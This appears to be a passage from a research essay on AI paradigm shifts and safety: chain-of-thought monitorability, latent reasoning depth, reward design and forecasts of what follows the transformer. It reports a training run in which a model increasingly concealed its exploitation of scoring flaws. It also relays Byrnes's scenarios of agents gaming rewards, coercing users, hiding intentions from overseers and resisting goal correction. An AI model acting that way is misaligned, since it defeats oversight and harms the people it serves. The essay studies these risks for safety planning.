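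Frontier models still do most of their extended reasoning in text, which Engels and colleagues describe as the norm, and OpenAI released Astra with additional monitoring of that reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model with a written chain of thought whose depth exceeded 17,000, and would be surprised if any closed one had more than twice that. So developers haven't moved to the fully latent designs at the bottom of the table. They may be cautious, or those designs may not yet work well enough at scale. draganover notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing how to move beyond monitoring chains of thought, which suggests that neither expects to rely on it indefinitely.

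### A rule about architecture or a rule about results

Several safety researchers responded to Astra by asking for standards. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrusted AI, proposed three measures in *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026). Companies would report the opaque serial depth of all their general-purpose models near the frontier, including unreleased prototypes, and outsiders would verify the figures. Companies would also share their evidence about monitorability with third parties, who would run their own experiments. Finally, each company would publish a policy on which architectures it considers risky and how it trades performance against monitorability.

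Rules on permitted designs would require inspectors to see what a company's chips were computing. The first part eases this problem. Redwood Research suggests that verifiers could interview employees and give them a way to report any figures that are false, without seeing the architecture at all. This is a weaker check than examining the code, but companies are much more likely to accept it.

The measure works only if people agree on what counts as readable. Sheffield and colleagues propose a deliberately permissive test. An output counts as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, if nobody has since added meanings that people can't read, and if nobody has trained the model to treat its words as a code for some other kind of data. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't disqualify an output, even if it makes the text hard to follow.

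That permissiveness lets a company work out the depth before training starts, from the architecture, the training plan and the model's intended use. Stopping the project is still fairly cheap then. By the time the company can test a finished model's monitorability, it may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars, which would give people who want to release the model a strong argument for doing so.

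A model can stay within a limit on depth while its reasoning becomes harder to monitor. If better base models alone reduce the need to write out reasoning, the limit would not stop that decline. Measuring depth can also raise false alarms. Sheffield and colleagues attribute the high figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, to a flaw in their definition of depth, since most of the model's extra depth comes from long sequences of very small calculations.

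People also disagree about how much depth is too much. Fabien Roger, a safety researcher, once set the limit at 100,000 serial operations without readable text. By his count, GPT-3 used about 400 per pass, so the limit would allow 250 loops. Geoffrey Irving of the AI Security Institute thinks a limit like that gives no real assurance. Experts on circuit complexity told him that a bound on depth has to be very low before anyone can conclude much about what a computation can't do.

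A commitment to results avoids these difficulties. A company would promise that overseers could still detect a given share of bad behaviour from the text. It could use any architecture that passed, including one with a harmless loop, but it would have to respond if monitorability fell for some other reason. But the promise depends heavily on the tests. Sheffield and colleagues point out that nobody has settled which tasks to use or how hard to push a model during testing, and a company that picks its own tests can pick lenient ones.

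The two kinds of rule fail in different ways, so using both, as Redwood Research proposes, seems sensible. A depth limit could serve as a warning before training, and developers could use a test of monitorability to decide whether to release the model. Kokotajlo asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard, adding that this needed "thoughtful technical specifications" as well as political will. A common standard would also reduce competitive pressure, since rivals would accept the same delay.

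### Rewarding steps or rewarding answers

Developers faced an earlier choice of this kind when they began using reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. They could reward each correct step of a solution or only a correct final answer. Rewarding steps looked safer because it trains a model to reason in ways people approve of, while a model rewarded only for answers might reach them through any kind of reasoning.

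In 2023, *Let's Verify Step by Step*, by Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, suggested that judging each step of a model's reasoning, the safer method, might also work better than judging only its final answer. The team collected about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps in solutions to maths problems. They trained one scoring model on those judgements and another on final answers alone, then used each to pick the best of many attempted solutions. The scorer trained on steps picked a correct solution to 78.2 percent of the problems, against 72.4 percent for the other. But the team used the scorers only to choose among finished solutions, and didn't test what would happen if a model were trained against them for a long time.

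DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, tried rewarding individual reasoning steps while developing its reasoning model R1, but gave up. Its January 2025 paper gives three reasons. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. They are also hard to check, because automatic judgements were unreliable and human ones don't scale. And when a second model does the judging, the model in training learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, so the developers have to keep retraining the judge. DeepSeek instead used simple rules that checked the final answer and the format. The first version trained this way improved its score on a hard American maths competition from 15.6 percent to 71 percent.

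This is much closer to Sutton's pattern than the choice between architectures is. Rewarding final answers could use far more computation than rewarding each step, because a computer could check the answers while people had to judge the steps. Rewards for final answers soon became the usual basis for training reasoning models, particularly in mathematics and programming. Anyone who had counted on step-by-step rewards for safety would have lost the argument within two years, as much because final-answer rewards were more convenient as because they performed better.

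The same paper describes a small example of the opposite choice. The first version of the model mixed languages and wrote reasoning that was hard to read. For the released version, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, although its tests showed that this slightly reduced performance. DeepSeek's stated reason was that people preferred readable text, not that overseers needed it. It accepted the loss despite being in a close race, presumably because its users would notice the difference.

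Since then, people have become less sure that rewarding the reasoning is the safer option. Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the rewards put direct pressure on the model's written thoughts. When the model exploited flaws in its scoring, it didn't mention doing so in 11.2 percent of cases at the start of the run and 36.4 percent by the end. In a comparable run where the reward didn't depend on the thoughts, the model continued to mention such behaviour about as often as before.

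This doesn't show that rewarding correct steps in a maths problem would have the same effect, but it helps explain OpenAI's commitment to leave the reasoning text alone. Rewarding only the answer, the method that won because it was simpler, also has a safety advantage that few of its critics expected, since it puts less pressure on a model to make its reasoning look good.

It may be possible to reward reasoning without this problem. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker, Anwar et al., 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's later output. It requires neither human labels nor a monitor whose approval the model could learn to win. The extra stage improved monitorability in all three tested models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor through earlier training. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models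 whose reasoning had not been degraded.

The method needs no human judgement of each step, so it avoids DeepSeek's main objections and could use more computation as it became available. It is too new for anyone to know whether frontier developers will adopt it. OpenAI's commitment, taken literally, would rule it out because the method puts direct pressure on the chain of thought. A commitment designed to protect monitorability could therefore block a method that improves it.

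### Six weeks

On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. If computing budgets grow fourfold a year, they grow by a factor of 4^(6/52), or about 1.17, in six weeks. Choosing a design that needs 17 percent more computation would therefore cause a delay of about six weeks.

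That would more than make up for the few percent of extra parameters in Steerling's concept module, but not for losing the 1.6-fold efficiency gain that Vegesna and Dahal attribute to greater depth, let alone for the hundredfold penalty of weight sparsity. Anthropic might have accepted a delay of more than six weeks for a larger benefit. But its smaller-scale research continued during the delay, so it lost less than six weeks of progress.

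Anthropic postponed a training run but didn't give up a more efficient design for a safer one, so the delay was not a choice of paradigm. The effects of such a choice would also last longer, because a company that picks a less efficient design may pay for extra computing each time a customer uses the model, whereas Anthropic can train whatever model it likes after six weeks.

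## Expert forecasts of the next paradigm

Safety actors who give up on influencing which AI paradigm comes next still have to decide which one to prepare for. Researchers and forecasters have published several predictions about what will follow today's language models, but they disagree about what would count as a new paradigm.

### A wager on the transformer

In 2022 the computer scientists Jonathan Frankle of Harvard and Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech bet on whether the transformer would still dominate language processing on 1 January 2027. The proposition, as quoted in Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money betting market on the outcome, is that "a Transformer-like model will continue to hold the state-of-the-art position" on "most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing". Frankle bet for it and Rush bet against it.

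Rush already expected to lose when he discussed the bet with Chris Potts in *Podcast episode: Sasha Rush* (Potts, 2022). He had taken the no side partly because he was optimistic that a small laboratory could still invent something radically new. But he thought teams that train very large models would avoid major changes even if a better architecture existed, because they have to plan years ahead. He also expected chip makers to build the transformer into their hardware, which would make alternatives harder to explore. He called the wager a bet on "the sociology of science" as much as on language processing. If Frankle wins, that won't show that the transformer is the most scalable design.

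The forecasting site Metaculus has a similar question about whether transformers will lead on most language-processing benchmarks on the same date. In about September 2024, a few months after the question was posted, 13 forecasters put the chance at 72 percent. A year later, 16 forecasters put it at 90 percent. The forecast had risen to 98 percent by November 2025 and was the same in November 2026, with 20 forecasters.

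Part of the rise came from the deadline getting closer. If the risk of an upset had been constant, one uneventful year would have raised the estimate from 72 percent to about 83 percent. The forecasters' estimate rose by more than that, so they also became more confident in the transformer. But there were only 20 forecasters, and their forecast, which has less than four weeks left to run in early December 2026, is little help to anyone planning for 2028.

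### What counts as a transformer

The wager's proposition doesn't define "Transformer-like". Rush told Potts he wasn't sure whether a diffusion model built mostly from transformer blocks would count, and that he would have to ask Frankle. A Manifold trader asked Rush about mixtures of experts and reported that they count if the experts are transformers. Another trader asked about hybrids such as Jamba, and someone who had bet on yes replied that these should count too. While traders debated these cases, the market stood at only 64 percent.

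A second market, Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*, has a more explicit test. The answer is no only if the leading architecture is "at least as different from Transformers as Transformers are from RNNs" (recurrent neural networks). A modified but recognisable transformer counts as yes, and so does a tie. The probability of yes stood at 97 percent in December 2025. By this standard, the mixture that Merrill and colleagues tested would probably count as a transformer, although most of its layers are recurrent.

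This loose wording matters for safety because looping and recurrent layers can greatly increase how much a model reasons without writing anything down. Frankle could win with a model that is much harder to monitor than any model from 2022.

The wager is also limited to architecture, while a paradigm also includes the training method. A transformer that learned everything from its own experience would count as a win for Frankle, despite being a new paradigm. One Manifold trader stopped betting against the transformer because he expected researchers to mostly give up looking for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead. If he is right, the paradigm could change without a new architecture.

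### Whether scaling will be enough

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed researchers for a report on the future of the field. Of the 475 respondents, 67 percent worked mainly in academia and 19 percent in corporate research, and about a fifth were students (AAAI, 2025). According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 76 percent thought scaling current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI.

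The survey's phrase, "scaling up current AI approaches", covers more than language models and doesn't specify how large a change would count as a new approach. A respondent who thought language models needed better memory and one who thought they were a dead end could both have answered "unlikely".

Probably far fewer than 475 people answered this question, because respondents chose which topics to comment on. Slightly over 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning, and 31 percent answered those on AI with a physical body. If the share who answered the AGI questions was in that range, the 76 percent represents roughly 110 to 200 people. Many respondents also seem to have favoured methods that did badly in the history Sutton describes. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8 percent thought symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level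 reasoning.

The survey is also old for this field. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 article from the news site Transformer, credits reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers for much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use. In early 2025, a respondent could reasonably have thought that "current approaches" meant larger text predictors with a little of this training added. That respondent may have been right about those systems but still underestimated what language models would soon be able to do.

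Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis was less pessimistic in a 2026 podcast quoted in the same article, putting the chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing at roughly 50 percent. Hassabis knows far more about frontier systems than most of the AAAI respondents do, but he also has a company to promote. The founders of rival projects do too, including LeCun at AMI Labs and the former DeepMind researcher David Silver, who raised over a billion dollars in April 2026 for a company built on reinforcement learning.

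Expert opinion is fairly good evidence of what developers will do in the next year or so, since some experts know which models are in training and a few make the decisions. For example, OpenAI recently hired Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, to study new architectures, which is some evidence against Scott Alexander's claim that leading laboratories won't risk pursuing alternatives. Expert opinion is much weaker evidence about which untested method would scale best, because experts mostly draw on the same published results. A second survey with the same answer would therefore add less than a single controlled experiment. Even experts who agree that something is missing may have completely different ideas of what it is.

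### Alexander's one chance in four

Forecasters are much less sure of the transformer over longer periods. In Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, they put the chance at 51 percent, even though the definition is broad enough to include several variants of attention.

*New Paradigms Won't Save You* puts a number on how soon an advance as large as the transformer might arrive. Alexander estimates a 25 percent chance within three years and a 50 percent chance within nine. He relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that things which have lasted a long time tend to last a long time more. He doesn't write out a formula, but his figures fit a standard version:

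P(no comparable advance in the next t years) = a/(a + t)

where a is the number of years since the last such advance. The transformer was nine years old when he wrote, so the chance of nothing comparable in three years is 9/12, or 75 percent.

The formula assumes that we are looking at the paradigm at a random moment in its life. There is then a one in four chance that more than three-quarters of its life is over. In that case, because the paradigm is nine years old, it has fewer than three years left.

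Applied in 2024, the rule gives the transformer about a 76 percent chance of lasting until January 2027, close to the 72 percent on Metaculus. Applied in November 2025, it gives 88 percent, while the forecasters were at 98 percent. They presumably had better information by then, because they could see what laboratories were building.

The estimate depends heavily on which past advance it is measured from, and the formula provides no way to choose one. Alexander's list of landmark discoveries also includes chain-of-thought reasoning, which he dates to 2024. If that were as large an advance as the transformer, the same formula would give a 25 percent chance of another within eight months. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, it gives a 25 percent chance within about five years.

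Alexander thinks progress will be faster than the rule predicts, because the number of AI researchers has grown enormously and AI systems will increasingly contribute. He also expects a new paradigm to mature quickly once it is found, because most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT were spent scaling up, and the computing clusters now exist. But he also argues that laboratories will ignore new paradigms for as long as scaling works. If so, a new paradigm could be discovered without becoming dominant, and the chance that a different paradigm is leading in three years must be lower than 25 percent. Even so, a safety actor with a five-year plan should take the possibility of a paradigm change seriously.

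### Learning from experience

Sutton expects the next big change to be in where AI systems get their data. Silver, who led the research behind AlphaZero, and Sutton predict in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that agents will learn mainly from the results of their own actions, and that this data will eventually "dwarf the scale of human data used in today's systems".

Besides the limited supply of good human data, they point out that an agent rewarded by human judges can't discover a strategy the judges don't appreciate. Their main recent example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for proving mathematical theorems. It started from about a hundred thousand human-written formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof-checking program.

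Few subjects have a proof checker, so Silver and Sutton propose "grounded rewards", which come from the consequences of an action. For a cake recipe, the system would learn from whether people liked the cake rather than from an expert's opinion of the recipe. A neural network would choose and combine such signals to suit the user's goal. If the user wanted to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's feedback would then correct the network's choices.

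Silver and Sutton call the transition "imminent" but give no date, and they don't compare how the two kinds of learning scale. Their evidence comes mostly from games and mathematics, where rewards are unusually clear. Language models have since made part of the transition by doing more reinforcement learning, but they still get most of their knowledge from human text. This may make it hard to tell when the forecast has come true.

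They acknowledge that agents pursuing long-term goals on their own give people fewer chances to intervene, and that moving away from human data and human ways of thinking may make AI harder to interpret. They think it "highly unlikely" that human language is the best medium for reasoning, and expect systems to find more efficient ones. If they are right, the pressure towards latent reasoning will be much stronger than the Astra episode suggests.

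They also see some safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning could notice that it was causing distress and change its behaviour, and people could correct a bad reward before it did much harm. Real-world trials also take time, which might slow AI self-improvement. That seems plausible for new drugs but not for software, where an agent can see the result of an experiment within minutes.

### Byrnes's reply

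Steven Byrnes agrees that the most powerful AI will be of this kind, but doesn't think Silver and Sutton know how to control it. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he writes that an agent rewarded for the user's step count could strap the tracker to a paint shaker, and a more powerful one could force the user to exercise. If the reward depends on the user's feedback, the agent could coerce the user into giving good feedback. Letting a network choose among combinations of a hundred signals doesn't help if every combination is dangerous.

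Developers currently deal with such problems by switching the system off, changing the reward and trying again. Byrnes expects this to work well for years and then fail suddenly, because an agent that is good enough at planning will foresee that correction would obstruct its plans and will hide its intentions until nobody can stop it.

A perfect reward might not be enough either, because an agent chooses its plans using a learned estimate of what is good, which can differ from the reward. Byrnes compares this to people who refuse to try an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicts. The drug would be highly rewarding, but they never experience the reward that could change their minds. An AI could similarly resist a correction to its goals.

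This is a strong objection to correcting rewards by trial and error. His claim that every reward anyone has proposed would be dangerous is harder to assess, because he supports it with examples rather than a proof. He thinks a good reward function probably exists but nobody has found it. Silver and Sutton describe their proposal as a sketch and say it can't guarantee perfect alignment, so the disagreement is largely about whether people should build such agents before solving the problem.

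### Which safety methods would carry over

Byrnes also explains why the good behaviour of language models gives little reason for optimism about agents that learn from experience. Language models pick up human habits directly because they learn to imitate human text. An agent that watches a man queue for ice cream learns only that queueing leads to ice cream. It has no reason to respect the queue unless doing so serves its existing goals.

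Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist, makes a similar point in the Transformer article. He thinks models trained on human writing inherit something close to ordinary human values, which developers can then adjust. He believes we may have "dodged a bullet" by commercialising these systems first.

If Sutton's forecast is right, language models will not be the winning paradigm, and safety methods adapted to them may not carry over. Monitoring chains of thought requires a system that reasons in words, and training a model to be helpful is easier when it starts out with human habits. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes doubts that using AIs to help supervise other AIs will work in the next paradigm. If he is right, that would remove one of the main hopes of the sweet lesson, since debate is a method of this kind. Securing computer networks and limiting what an agent can access should carry over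 better, because they depend less on how the agent thinks.

Byrnes estimates that over 90 percent of researchers in AGI safety and alignment focus on language models. This is reasonable if language models become dangerous first, which now seems quite likely. But it leaves very few people preparing for a different paradigm, and Alexander's estimate implies that one could appear before this decade ends.

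Sutton's forecast also suggests that steering has limits. If learning from experience makes much better use of computation, a safety actor can't expect to keep language models ahead indefinitely. But if language models are easier to align, the caution that Rush expected from large laboratories is helping safety for now, and steering could mean prolonging language models' lead instead of promoting a replacement.

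The change may also be gradual if language models increasingly learn from experience, as Patel suggested they could. Byrnes already sees small but increasing amounts of callous behaviour in language models as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. If the change is gradual, safety methods might also weaken gradually, and researchers could check for this by testing the same methods on models trained with increasing amounts of reinforcement learning.
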